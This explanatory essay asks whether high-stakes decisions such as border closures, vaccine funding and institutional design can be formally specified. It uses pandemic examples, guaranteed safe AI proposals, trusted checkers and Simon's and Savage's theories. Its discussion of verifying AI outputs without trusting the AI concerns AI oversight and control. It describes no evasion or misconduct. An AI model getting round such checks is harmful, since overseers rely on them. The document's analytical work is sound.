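# The argument that the most consequential decisions are the least formalizable

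## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, design or plan meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers already use it for aircraft controllers and medical devices. Several research programmes now propose to apply it to the output of advanced AI systems, so that people could rely on an AI's work without trusting the AI. Some sceptics accept the mathematics but argue that the decisions with the most influence over the future, such as choosing a strategy or designing an institution, are the ones that nobody can state precisely enough for a machine to check. If they are right, mathematical guarantees will mainly cover the AI work that has the least influence.

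### Five decisions in a pandemic

During a pandemic, a government might ask a capable AI system for a weekly plan for sending vaccine doses to clinics. It might also ask for advice on whether to close the borders, a message to the public, a design for the agency that will run the response, and a recommendation on which vaccine technology to fund.

The dose plan is easy to state as a mathematical problem. The government wants the plan that prevents the most harm without sending out more doses than exist or giving any clinic more than it can handle. *Optimizing two-dose vaccine resource allocation to combat a pandemic* sets out one such problem in full. The goal is to minimise total deaths in intensive care and on general wards across age groups and time periods, subject to many equations for how people move between stages of the disease. Scroggins, Goodson and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial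 Optimization to Improve COVID-19 Vaccine Allocation*, solved a simpler version for Missouri's 115 counties in the first half of 2021. They estimated that the best plan would have led to 5,926 fewer cases and 106 fewer deaths than the state's actual allocation.

Neither border closure nor a national lockdown has this form. Epidemiologists can model parts of the decision. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reported that the UK's public inquiry cited modelling in which a mandatory lockdown about a week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. But to check the decision itself, a program would also need a rule for weighing deaths against lost schooling, income and liberty, and a forecast of how people would behave under the order. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the chair, Baroness Hallett, concluded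 that ministers had done "too little, too late", but also that there was "often no right answer or good outcome". Her recommendations concentrate on how the UK's four governments organise their decision-making, which is the same kind of problem as the agency-design request. Nobody has written a definition of a good structure that a program could test them against. A message to the public is no easier to check, because its success depends on how millions of people take it and on whether they still believe the government a year later.

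No one could have checked the funding decision in 2020 either, although it looks more technical. *Option-based guarantees to accelerate urgent, high-risk vaccines* notes that it was "by no means obvious" that any front-runner would win approval, and that the US regulator had said it would accept a vaccine that was only 50 percent effective. Governments hedged by spreading their money over several technologies, including the then unproven mRNA type, as *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines* describes. The American purchase orders alone came to $29.2 billion, according to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*. A program could have confirmed that the orders stayed within budget, but not that they included the right technologies.

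That choice mattered a great deal. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in 185 countries in their first year. In the Missouri model, the optimised plan averted 1,301 deaths, only 106 of them through better placement of the doses. Having a vaccine therefore mattered roughly twelve times as much as sending it to the right counties. This comparison somewhat overstates the importance of the funding decision, because more than one technology worked and a worse choice might still have produced a vaccine. Even so, the size of the difference helps explain why the case appeals to sceptics.

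### Specification, certificate and checker

A specification states precisely what an output must satisfy. For the dose plan, it consists of the limits and, if the government wants the best plan rather than just a permissible one, the requirement that no other plan within the limits does better. Checking that a plan stays within the limits takes only addition. Checking that it is the best looks much harder, because the number of possible plans is enormous. The AI can avoid this difficulty by supplying the output with a certificate, which is evidence that the output meets the specification.

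A small invented example shows how a certificate works. The government has 1,000 doses and two clinics. A dose at clinic A prevents 0.03 infections on average, a dose at clinic B prevents 0.02, and clinic A can give at most 600. The AI proposes 600 doses for A and 400 for B, which prevents 18 + 8 = 26 infections. As a certificate it attaches two numbers, 0.02 for each dose in the supply and 0.01 for each place at clinic A. Now take any rival plan, sending *a* doses to A and *b* to B. The number of infections it prevents is

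0.03*a* + 0.02*b* = 0.02(*a* + *b*) + 0.01*a* ≤ 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 600 = 26,

because *a* + *b* cannot exceed 1,000 and *a* cannot exceed 600. No rival beats 26, and the check took one line of arithmetic without a look at a single rival.

Mathematicians call the two numbers dual variables. Scroggins and colleagues computed such numbers for Missouri, where each shows roughly how many cases one more dose in a given week would have prevented. They could do so because they kept their problem convex, and certificates of this kind are normally available for convex problems. More realistic epidemic models lead to problems that are not convex. *Dynamic Vaccine Allocation for Control of Human-Transmissible Disease* calls it "at present impossible" to guarantee that an allocation under such a model is the best one. So even for the most tractable of the five requests, a program can confirm that a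 plan respects the limits, but the plan may be the best only in a simplified model.

The program that examines the certificate is called the trusted checker. It is small, well understood, and built to accept an output only if valid evidence comes with it. It can be small because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules, and the checker takes the steps one at a time. Finding a proof requires picking the right steps out of a vast number of possible ones, and most sequences lead nowhere. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Tegmark (2025) compares the search to finding a needle in a haystack and the check to confirming that the thing in one's hand is a needle. He says 300 lines of Python are enough for the check. In the workflow he proposes, a human writes the specification and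 an AI writes both the program and the proof. In late 2025 he reported that AI systems managed this on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean, three languages for which verification tools exist. The AI doesn't need to be transparent or trustworthy, because a bad proof fails the check.

A valid proof does not show that the specification captures what people want, or that the mathematical description of the world behind it is accurate. Stanford Medicine ran into the first problem in December 2020, when it used a rules-based formula to rank its staff for the first vaccine doses. The inputs included age, job and public health guidance, according to STAT News' *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford’s vaccine distribution algorithm* (2020). Residents, the trainee doctors who were treating Covid patients at the bedside, were mostly young and had no assigned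 location in the hospital. Both facts lowered their ranking, according to an account reported by NPR (2020). ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) describes the result. Checking the list against the formula would have revealed no error, because the fault was in the formula.

Even a careful specification includes a choice that proof does not settle. *Optimizing Spatio-Temporal Allocation of the COVID-19 Vaccine Under Different Epidemiological Landscapes* compares two reasonable aims, minimizing symptomatic infections and minimizing deaths. In two scenarios the choice of aim hardly mattered. In another, with doses for 30 to 60 percent of the population, the plan with the fewest infections favoured high-risk districts, while the plan with the fewest deaths covered the elderly everywhere first. Either plan could come with a certificate,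 but somebody would still have to choose between them.

The description of the world can be wrong even when the goal is specified correctly. Scroggins and colleagues assumed that counties used every dose they received, but some doses went unused. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) likewise argues that a robot's program can provably meet a correct specification and still act unsafely if its picture of its surroundings is wrong. Using AI to write specifications does not yet remove the difficulty. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translation from ordinary language usually produces well-formed formal statements, but that these often fail to preserve the original meaning. It warns that a sound proof based on a mistranslated statement can give false assurance.

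### Guaranteed safe AI

Sceptics most often aim the argument at guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines by three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the part of the world that the guarantee concerns. The safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. It has to rule out harmful outcomes but need not identify the best one. For example, it might require that the chance of hospitals running out of beds stay below one in a thousand. The verifier produces auditable evidence that the AI or its output meets the specification relative to the world model. Outputs that fail do not take effect.

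Each component comes in grades. World models range from none, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to formally verified abstractions of physical law. Safety specifications range from hand-written rules for a few limited properties to a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context. The lowest grade of verifier is ad hoc testing. Dalrymple and colleagues count only the top few grades of verifier as strong guarantees, including a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

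The world model must allow for everything that can really happen, but it doesn't have to be exact and may also allow for things that can't. Specialists call this a sound overapproximation, and anything impossible in such a model is also impossible in reality. For human behaviour, the proposal is to admit a set of possible behaviours for each person and require safety under all of them. This keeps the guarantee valid but rules out more plans. A model of border closure that admitted everything from full compliance to mass defiance might well rule out every plan.

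Dalrymple and colleagues quantify how doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a one percent chance of error each week, that lower bound is 96 percent after four weeks and 59 percent after a year. The risk might be acceptable for a month-long dose plan, but not for an agency that should last for decades, whose design is important because its effects last so long.

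The proponents concede a good part of this. Dalrymple and colleagues say that specifications become harder to write as the setting becomes more open-ended, and that social phenomena cannot be modelled as rigorously as a sensor. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area but describes sound abstractions of physical laws as still "challenging to construct". The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs a programme of this kind called Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, divides applications much as a sceptic would. It lists vaccine supply chains as a possible application in decision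 support but puts epidemiology under scientific modelling, where the aim is to make models easier to audit and "not certified autonomy".

### The premises

The argument has three premises.

1. A few kinds of decision (strategy, persuasion, the design of institutions and the choice of research problems) carry most of the leverage over the future.
2. Decisions of these kinds resist formal specification.
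3. More generally, formalizability tends to fall as stakes rise.

Conclusion: certification covers mainly the AI work that matters least.

A task is formalizable if someone can write its success conditions in a language precise enough that any output either meets them or doesn't. Leverage is the influence of one decision on many later decisions and their outcomes. Stakes are the difference in outcome between deciding well and deciding badly. A decision can have both high stakes and high leverage, as the bet on mRNA did, or high stakes and little leverage. The controller for a dam's floodgates, for example, has high stakes because a failure would flood the valley, but little leverage because it affects few later decisions.

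The argument rests mainly on premises 1 and 2. Because a certificate needs a specification to certify against, they imply that certification misses most of the consequential decisions. An early source for the second premise, as it applies to research, is *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue about an imagined AI that reveals only whether a given theorem has a machine-checked proof. One speaker objects that "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them".

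Premise 3, the inverse-relation claim, extends the point beyond the four kinds of decision, and the word "least" in the conclusion depends on it. Without it, certification might miss the most important decisions and still cover many that are nearly as important. Donald Schön, who studied how professionals work, stated a version of it in the 1980s. It is also the premise most open to objection, because it is about stakes, whereas the first premise is about leverage, and the floodgates count against it. As a claim about a tendency, it can hold despite some exceptions, but only so many. The pandemic case illustrates the premises but cannot establish them, since anyone can choose five decisions that fit.

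The argument's conclusion is about how much certification covers, which leaves open how much certification would improve safety. The main reply is that every route to catastrophe must use some step that engineers can specify and guard, so certification could do much for safety even if its coverage is limited.

### A strong and a weak reading

In premise 2, "resist" can mean that such decisions can never be formalized or, more weakly, that people will formalize them last and least fully.

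On the strong reading, no progress in tools would ever let a checker verify a border closure or an agency's charter. Governments that wanted an AI's help with such decisions would have to rely on human review and on evidence about the AI's own aims, or not delegate them at all. Research on richer specification languages would still lead to safer firewalls and better dose plans, but it would not make these government decisions checkable.

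On the weak reading, the question is whether specification tools will reach strategy and institutional design before governments and firms hand those decisions to AI systems. Delaying delegation is then more valuable, because the tools may catch up in the meantime, whereas on the strong reading a delay would not have that benefit. Ammann lists among the programme's open questions how fast its methods can spread from cybersecurity into other engineering and decision support. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to speed this up by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results.

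The evidence so far favours the weak reading. Poor translation into formal language and intractable epidemic models are limits of present methods, and no number of such failures proves that success is impossible. The strong reading needs an argument of principle, for example that people will never agree on what a good outcome of a border closure would be. But even the weak reading is troubling for anyone who hopes to rely on guarantees, because a government can already ask an AI for advice on strategy and act on the answer without waiting for a specification.

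## What makes a decision formalizable

An attempt to formalize a decision like closing a border might fail because nobody has collected a necessary fact or because people haven't reached a necessary agreement. Whether certification could ever cover the decision depends on which is missing, since more data would help only with the fact.

### Three requirements

To formalize a decision about the world, someone has to be able to represent the situation, infer the relevant facts and specify what counts as success. A theorem only has to be stated in a formal language, but the success of a decision also depends on things in the world, such as people and viruses.

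Representing a situation means listing the states it can be in, the actions available, and the dynamics, which are the rules for how each action changes the state. In a dose plan, the states might be the numbers of people at each stage of infection, the actions are shipments, and the dynamics are the equations of an epidemic model. Representation fails when people cannot settle what belongs on the lists. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells Donald Schön's account of eight experts who tried to solve malnutrition in Cali, Colombia. Nutritionists looked for the best diet that families could buy at current prices. Agronomists wanted to raise the harvest, which was too small to feed everyone. Public health specialists pointed to intestinal parasites, economists to poverty, and others to the fertile land that went to export crops. Each group could have built a respectable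 model, but the models would have had different variables. A model of diets and prices, for example, cannot represent a plan to redistribute land.

Inference fails when a model can represent a fact but nobody can find out in time whether it is true or how likely it is. Shaw visited a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room with data from the whole site. The room gave the company less control than expected, because experienced operators used to anticipate trouble from a new smell or a change of sound as they walked around. A model of the plant could easily include a failing seal, for example, but the evidence of one no longer reached anyone.

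Success is hard to specify when people cannot say what they want. A client may leave out an expectation because it seems too obvious to mention, or because it belongs to a culture so familiar that the client has never put it into words. Shaw calls such context implicit if someone could in principle infer it from other information, and tacit if people often cannot articulate it at all. Even when a requirement is fully stated, someone still has to translate it into a specification in the machine's language, and no proof can show that the two match because the original requirement is not formal.

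Representation and a specified success condition are enough to give the question a definite answer. Inference is also required, because a trusted checker cannot use an answer that nobody can reach before acting.

### Well-structured problems, wicked problems and small worlds

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, called a problem well structured to the extent that it has some or all of six characteristics:

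1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical process for applying it.
2. At least one "problem space" can represent the initial state, the goal state and every other state that the solver may reach or consider.
3. Such a space can also represent the moves between states, including moves that the solver considers but that turn out to be illegal.
4. One or more problem spaces can represent any knowledge that the solver can acquire about the problem.
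5. If the problem involves acting on the external world, the representation of actions and their effects reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only practicable amounts of computation and search.

Simon's first characteristic is a specification of success. The second, third and fifth concern representation, and the fourth concerns what the solver can learn. He also requires practicability, so how structured a problem is depends on the computing power available.

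Hardly anything meets this standard. Even the search for a proof in formal logic falls short on the fourth criterion, because an ingenious solver may borrow an analogy or a truth table from outside the original language. An architect designing a house has no definite test for a good one, and nobody could list in advance every structure and material that might come up. Simon's own list includes ice and camel hides. He concluded, admitting that he exaggerated slightly, that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalized.

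A checker needs less than a solver, though. A trusted checker can verify a proof however haphazard the search that found it. It needs the test in the first characteristic and, for decisions that affect the world, something like the fifth. Simon's fifth characteristic requires complete accuracy, but a sound overapproximation is enough for a checker.

Simon also described how people give structure, piece by piece, to a problem that lacks it. The architect breaks "house" into a floor plan and a structure, then the structure into supports and roofing, until each piece is a tractable problem. When the British navy designed a battleship, some fourteen departments worked this way and settled their conflicts in conferences. The method's weakness is that requirements get lost between the pieces. A finished design can pass every test the designers remember to apply and still violate a requirement from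 an earlier stage.

Critics of early AI objected that the hard part of solving a problem is giving it structure. Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell replied that, if so, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be a problem for anyone, because its structure would serve for the others. Their reply suggests that formalizing a decision is more worthwhile when the decision recurs. A government that ships vaccine every week can use one specification fifty times, but it may use a specification for closing its borders only once.

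Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, described social problems in which experience carries over badly. They called these problems wicked and gave them ten properties. Four concern representation:

- A wicked problem has no definitive formulation.
- It has no enumerable set of potential solutions and no well-described set of permissible operations.
- Planners can consider it a symptom of another problem.
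- They can explain it in numerous ways, and the explanation they choose determines the resolution, as in Cali.

Three properties of wicked problems concern success: solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, there is no stopping rule, and there is no immediate or ultimate test of a solution. Two more make inference difficult, since every attempt is one-shot, with no room for trial and error, and every wicked problem is essentially unique. The tenth property, that planners have no right to be wrong because they are liable for the consequences, concerns responsibility rather than structure.

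Some of these properties are less of an obstacle than they seem. Every optimization problem, including the dose plan, has better and worse solutions, so that property doesn't prevent formalization. The lack of a stopping rule matters little for a safety specification, which only has to mark some outcomes as unacceptable. Uniqueness is a greater obstacle, because earlier cases provide no evidence and the specification can't be reused. The solution's dependence on how the problem is explained is also a greater obstacle, because a planner with the wrong explanation can perfectly satisfy the specification based on it.

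The statistician Leonard Savage had already put a similar limit on his own theory of rational choice in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In the theory, an act *f* assigns a consequence *f*(*s*) to every state of the world *s*. Savage proved that people whose preferences obey certain axioms act as if they had a probability *P* for each state and a utility *u* for each consequence, and chose the act with the highest expected utility,

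Σ *P*(*s*) *u*(*f*(*s*)).

Leonard Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With two states (the egg is good or rotten) and three acts, there are six results to compare. For example, if the cook uses the saucer and the egg is good, the result is a six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash.

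Savage held that the theory applies only to "small worlds" like this one, where a person can list everything relevant in advance. He thought it ridiculous to apply it to a whole life, and beyond human power to apply it fully even to a picnic or a game of chess. Each state of a small world groups together many states of the real world. "Good egg" includes worlds where the guests are hungry and worlds where they have cancelled. This does no harm if a finer description would rank the acts the same way. But an egg can also smell fine and carry salmonella, and if that is likely enough, the cook should throw it away. The cook could not discover this by calculating with only the two original states. Savage could offer no criteria for choosing a small world and suspected that the choice rested on judgement and experience. Even a complete formalization therefore depends on an informal judgement that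 it leaves out nothing important.

### Measurable, predictable and checkable after the fact

"Measurable" and "formalizable" mean different things, though people often use the first as if it meant the second. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI can take over any task that someone can reduce to a metric. But a hospital can measure its waiting times to the minute without anyone having said what a good hospital is. Conversely, "no member of the delegation has leaked the draft" is a precise condition that no instrument measures.

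Whether a decision can be formalized is also separate from whether its outcome can be predicted. Nobody can predict the roll of a fair die, but a bet on it is completely formalizable because the probabilities and payoffs are exact. An experienced editor, by contrast, may reliably predict which of two public messages readers will trust without being able to state what makes a message trustworthy.

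A formalizable decision is most easily confused with one that can be checked after the fact. Catalini and colleagues point out that someone who recognises good work on inspection may still be unable to write a contract for it, because the criteria are tacit or depend on context. *LLM verification* (2025) distinguishes properties whose ground truth is human judgement, which are easy to verify, from those whose ground truth lies in the world, which are hard to verify. A panel of readers can decide in an afternoon whether a vaccination appeal is clear, but it may take months to establish whether the appeal raised vaccination rates. Neither check requires anyone to have specified in advance what makes an appeal good.

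AI systems can learn a task from checks of this kind. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that how easily an AI can be trained on a task depends on five properties: agreement about what good solutions are, fast verification, verification of many solutions at once, low noise, and the ability to rank solutions by quality. Only the first resembles formalizability, and people can agree on examples of good solutions without having a definition of one. An AI might therefore become very good at a task even if nobody could certify any of its outputs.

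### Costly to specify, cheap to verify

If checking the output is cheap enough, a specification might seem unnecessary. Catalini and colleagues give a condition for safe automation that has this implication. For a task *i*, let *c*<sub>A</sub> be the cost of automating it and *c*<sub>H</sub> the cost for a human expert to verify the output. Let *w* be the wage of a person who could do the task instead, and *B* the most that anyone will pay for verification. Automation is safe if and only if

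*c*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) < *w* and *c*<sub>H</sub>(*i*) < *B*.

The condition does not include the cost of specifying the task, and Catalini and colleagues stress that it can hold even if that cost goes to infinity.

They model the cost of verification as

*c*<sub>H</sub>(*i*) = *w*(*S*) × *t*(*i*) / *S*,

where *t* is the feedback latency, meaning the time until the truth about an outcome comes out, *S* is the expert's stock of experience, and *w*(*S*) is the wage that such experience commands. Latency raises the cost because the expert remains liable in the meantime. Take invented figures of 100 an hour for the wage and 10 for *S*. An outcome that shows itself within an hour then costs 10 to verify, and one that takes five years, or about 44,000 hours, costs 440,000. More experience doesn't always help. If it doubles while the wage triples, verification becomes 50 percent more expensive. In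 the model, growing computing power makes more and more tasks cheap to automate, while verification remains tied to the supply of experienced people. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify make up what Catalini and colleagues call the runaway risk zone.

The condition seems to answer premise 2, the claim that the most consequential decisions resist specification. Whether it does depends on whether the infinite cost is that of specifying how to do the task or what the result must be. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples of easy verification. Nobody can write instructions for discovering a new proof, but the theorem specifies exactly what the proof must establish, so a trusted checker can verify the proof without such instructions. With a house, there is no statement of what the client wants. The client may still recognise a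 good design at a glance, so verification is easy, but it yields only one person's approval and no certificate.

Some tasks are easy to specify but hard to verify, and others are the reverse. Catalini and colleagues mention thalidomide, which chemists synthesised before biologists could verify its long-term effects. One sentence is enough to specify that a drug must not cause birth defects, but the evidence that thalidomide caused them came only after thousands of affected babies had been born.

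Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee a correct output, because an expert who can be afforded may still miss an error. Catalini and colleagues include the cost of specification only in an informal extension, so they assume it is irrelevant for some tasks rather than deriving this from their core model. Using one AI to verify another would be cheaper, but they warn that both may miss the same errors. A trusted checker avoids this danger by following a few fixed rules, but it needs a specification to do so.

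### Does writing knowledge down destroy it?

The strong reading needs an argument of principle, and *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) offers one. *Metis* is a Greek word that the political scientist James Scott used for knowledge that comes only from practical experience, and Li distinguishes two kinds. Operational metis is familiarity with a particular system, such as an engineer's sense of how one company's servers fail. It is hard to write down, but a sufficiently detailed manual could in principle replace it, and automation can gradually absorb it. Constitutive metis is knowledge that formalization destroys.

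Li's main example is an oncologist planning treatment for a 72-year-old with stage III lung cancer, two other illnesses and a family divided over the goals of care. The patient may have no settled view of what "quality of life" means until the doctor asks. The doctor's reading of the illness also changes the patient's understanding of it, unlike a pilot's knowledge of a harbour, which doesn't change the channels.

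This entanglement, which Li calls reflexivity, does not by itself prevent formalization. Suppose a government publishes a forecast that a share *p* of people will obey a rule, and publishing it changes the share who obey to 0.3 + 0.5*p*. A model that includes this effect can forecast 0.6 and be right, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. For the patient, the obstacle is mostly timing. Nobody can write the patient's wishes into a specification before the conversation. Afterwards, the doctor can record them, for instance as a refusal of any treatment that requires a long hospital stay, and a program can check plans against the record. The patient may later change their mind, which is a reason to ask again.

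Li's next reason is that constitutive metis involves values, which data cannot settle. Li borrows the organisational theorist Karl Weick's distinction between uncertainty, where inference fails because information is missing, and equivocality, where people interpret the same information in conflicting ways and fail to agree on a representation or on what counts as success. One of Li's cases is a statute that forbids lenders "unjustified disparate impact" without saying which of more than thirty measures of fairness applies. Some of these measures are mathematically incompatible, as an invented example shows. Of 100 applicants in one group, 50 would default, and of 100 in another, 20 would. A program catches 80 percent of the defaulters in each group, and in each group 80 percent of the people it rejects are defaulters. In the first group it rejects 40 defaulters and 10 of the 50 good borrowers,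 or 20 percent. In the second it rejects 16 defaulters and 4 of the 80 good borrowers, or 5 percent. The program is fair by the first two measures, but unfair by the share of good borrowers it rejects. As long as the default rates differ, no program that catches some defaulters but also rejects some good borrowers can be fair by all three.

That impossibility is real, but each of the measures is fully formal. Somebody has to choose among them, and a program can then check compliance. The choice won't settle every future case. Li cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that legal terms have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubt. A written standard will therefore stay incomplete, but this doesn't mean that nobody can write one.

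Li's remaining reason is accountability. A diagnosis signed by a physician differs socially from the same diagnosis made by an algorithm. This may be a good reason to keep a person in charge, but the content of the diagnosis can still be written down. A routine tax return, which Li uses to illustrate accountability, is trivial to compute, yet someone must still sign it under penalty of perjury.

The evidence that constitutive metis is a separate kind of knowledge is thin. Li argues from theory, without an experiment. One of the stronger examples is IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations oncologists rejected in up to half of cases because the system ignored patients' other illnesses, the local supply of drugs, insurance and cultural preferences. At least the first three are ordinary facts that someone could have entered in a database. Li also concedes that the range of tasks AI can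 handle changes. AI can now largely handle simple tax preparation reliably, which Li explains by saying that the task's essential difficulty was reducible to pattern-matching. If every task AI masters turns out never to have needed constitutive metis, no success can count against the theory. Simon had noticed the same problem with the term "ill structured", which people define by what it is not. Such categories shrink as explanations improve, but nobody can prove them empty while one unexplained case remains.

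Constitutive metis probably exists in a narrow form. Formalizing an apology, for example, does destroy something, because the apology loses much of its worth if the hearer learns that the speaker was following a checklist. But few decisions consist wholly of acts like this. For the rest, Li gives good reasons to expect that a specification will come late and leave gaps, which makes formalizing them difficult but not impossible.

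### Four hard examples

Simon used chess to show how far computability in principle can be from computability in practice. Choosing a chess move seems the easiest decision to formalize, because the rules give a complete representation, both players see the whole position, and a move is best if no other move guarantees a better result against every defence. In practice, programs instead choose the move that scores highest on an approximate evaluation. A certificate is feasible when the win is near. If White claims a forced mate in three and Black has about 30 legal replies each time, the certificate has to cover 30 × 30 = 900 lines of play, which a checker can examine in an instant. If the win is 40 replies away instead of two, the same method needs 30<sup>40</sup>, or about 10<sup>59</sup>, lines. Chess engines now beat every human player, but the evidence for their strength is their results,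 because in most positions they cannot prove that their move is best.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and AI systems predict the shape from the sequence. Coordinates represent the shape well, and researchers can state success exactly. They lay the predicted structure over the measured one and compute the root-mean-square deviation,

√( (1/*N*) Σ *d*<sub>*i*</sub>² ),

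where *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the distance between the predicted and the measured position of atom *i*, and *N* is the number of atoms. "Below two ångströms" then has a definite answer. Getting it takes a laboratory experiment, which can last months. Catalini and colleagues put protein folding beside mathematical proof, but a proof carries its evidence with it and a predicted structure does not. Before the experiment, a program can do little more than reject predictions that break basic chemistry, for example by making atoms overlap. The specification may also miss the purpose. Someone who wants to design a drug needs to know how the protein moves and binds in a living cell, and one accurate snapshot may not show that.

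Tax law supplies most of the specification for a tax assessment. If the tax is 20 percent of income above 10,000, someone who earns 40,000 owes 6,000, and a checker can confirm the figure. It cannot confirm that the taxpayer has declared all cash income, which has to be inferred from evidence. It also cannot decide whether a trip was "reasonably necessary" for a business, because that phrase has borderline cases. The tax office can deal with both problems by treating the declaration and an official's ruling on the trip as inputs. The certificate then shows that the assessment is correct if the declaration is complete and the ruling stands. For an employee with one salary and no deductions, neither problem may arise.

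Li's cancer patient raises difficulties under all three requirements. Doctors can represent the stage of the tumour, the drugs and the doses, but not everything that makes a remaining year worth living. They can estimate survival from earlier patients, though few will have had the same combination of illnesses. They can only judge from talking to the family whether a daughter who insists on aggressive treatment speaks for the patient or out of her own grief. And the patient may not decide how much suffering a few more months are worth until the choice is close. A safety specification still covers part of the plan. A checker could confirm that no dose exceeds the limit for the patient's kidney function and that no two drugs have a known dangerous interaction. It would reject some harmful plans, but the patient and the doctor would still have to choose between longer life and greater comfort.

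The table compares the four examples by requirement and by what a checker could confirm before anyone acts.

| Decision | Representation | Inference | Success | What a checker could confirm in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess move | Complete | Position fully visible, but most outcomes take too long to compute | Exact | A forced win that is only a few moves away |
| Predicted protein structure | Good for one shape, weaker for behaviour in a living cell | Sequence known, but the true shape requires an experiment | Exact for a given error limit, which may miss the purpose | Consistency with basic chemistry |
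| Tax assessment | Good wherever legal categories are clear | Depends on honest and complete declarations | Exact except for open terms such as "reasonable" | The calculation, given the declared facts and official rulings |
| Cancer treatment plan | Partial | Rough probabilities from similar patients, with wishes known only through conversation | Emerges late and may change | Dose limits and known drug interactions |

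## Whether stakes and formalizability run in opposite directions

The inverse-relation claim is that higher-stakes decisions tend to be less formalizable. Testing this requires measuring both stakes and formalizability, and different reasonable measures of stakes can give different results.

### Stakes, irreversibility and leverage

The stakes of a decision are the difference between deciding well and deciding badly, so a decision can concern something enormous and still have low stakes. If a general must choose between two roads that are equally safe and fast, the choice hardly matters, even if the war depends on the army's arrival.

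Irreversibility is the difficulty of getting back to the earlier situation, or to one about as good. It is a matter of degree, and it raises the stakes because the damage from a mistake has longer to build up. If a mistake costs *d* lives a week, people take *t* weeks to correct it, and correcting it costs a further *r* lives, the total loss is

*d* × *t* + *r*.

Suppose a city moves its ambulances to new stations, and one more person dies each week as a result. If the city notices and moves them back after three weeks, the change will have caused three deaths, but if it has sold the old stations and needs ten years to replace them, the total will be about 520.

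A judge's ruling in an ordinary dispute affects the two parties, but one that sets a precedent also influences every later case that follows it. That wider influence usually raises the stakes, but it also makes them hard to add up, because someone who counts all the harm from a bad precedent and then adds the harm in each later case counts the same harm twice.

The total stakes of a class of decisions are the number of decisions multiplied by their average stakes. An invented example shows how much depends on whether one looks at the total or at the single decision. Drivers in some country make a billion braking decisions a year, each with stakes of one millionth of a life. The government makes ten policy decisions a year, each with stakes of 100 lives. The totals are

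1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000 lives and 10 × 100 = 1,000 lives.

A policy decision has 100 million times the stakes of a braking decision, but braking decisions are so much more common that the total stakes are equal. With twice as much traffic, the total would be higher for braking.

The argument's conclusion is about how much of the important work certification covers, so total stakes are a better measure than stakes per decision. A single specification for automatic brakes can apply to a billion braking decisions. Stakes per decision are more useful for deciding how much scrutiny a particular choice deserves.

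A sceptic can reply that one decision may determine many others. If every car has the same automatic brakes, the engineers who choose when the brakes come on affect every braking decision. A better choice that prevented a tenth of the 1,000 deaths would save 100 lives, as many as a policy decision. This choice is also harder to formalize than the braking itself, because brakes that come on earlier also come on needlessly more often, and somebody has to decide how much needless braking is acceptable.

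### Big decisions in one person's life

In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that the usual theory of rational choice applies to ordinary decisions but may not apply to very small or very big ones. She compared the theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large.

An earlier version of the essay, Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* from the mid-1980s, gives four features of a big decision. It is likely to transform a person's core beliefs and desires. It is irrevocable, either strictly or because going back would be prohibitively difficult. The person knows both things when deciding. Afterwards, the person keeps the rejected option in mind as a standard for judging how life has turned out. Her examples include Edward VIII giving up the throne to marry, and a gifted young person choosing between the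 concert piano and mathematics.

Decision theory has trouble with choices that transform the person making them. Savage's formula for expected utility contains one utility function, *u*, which represents what the person wants. If the decision changes what the person wants, there are two such functions, and they may differ. Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become as boring as his friends had. He had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. Suppose that beforehand he would have rated life without children at 8 and life with them at 4, and that afterwards he would have reversed the ratings. The theory's recommendation then depends on which ratings he uses, and he couldn't have known the later ones in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul has since made such "transformative choices" a subject of wider study, with parenthood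 as a leading case (Oxford University Press, 2021).

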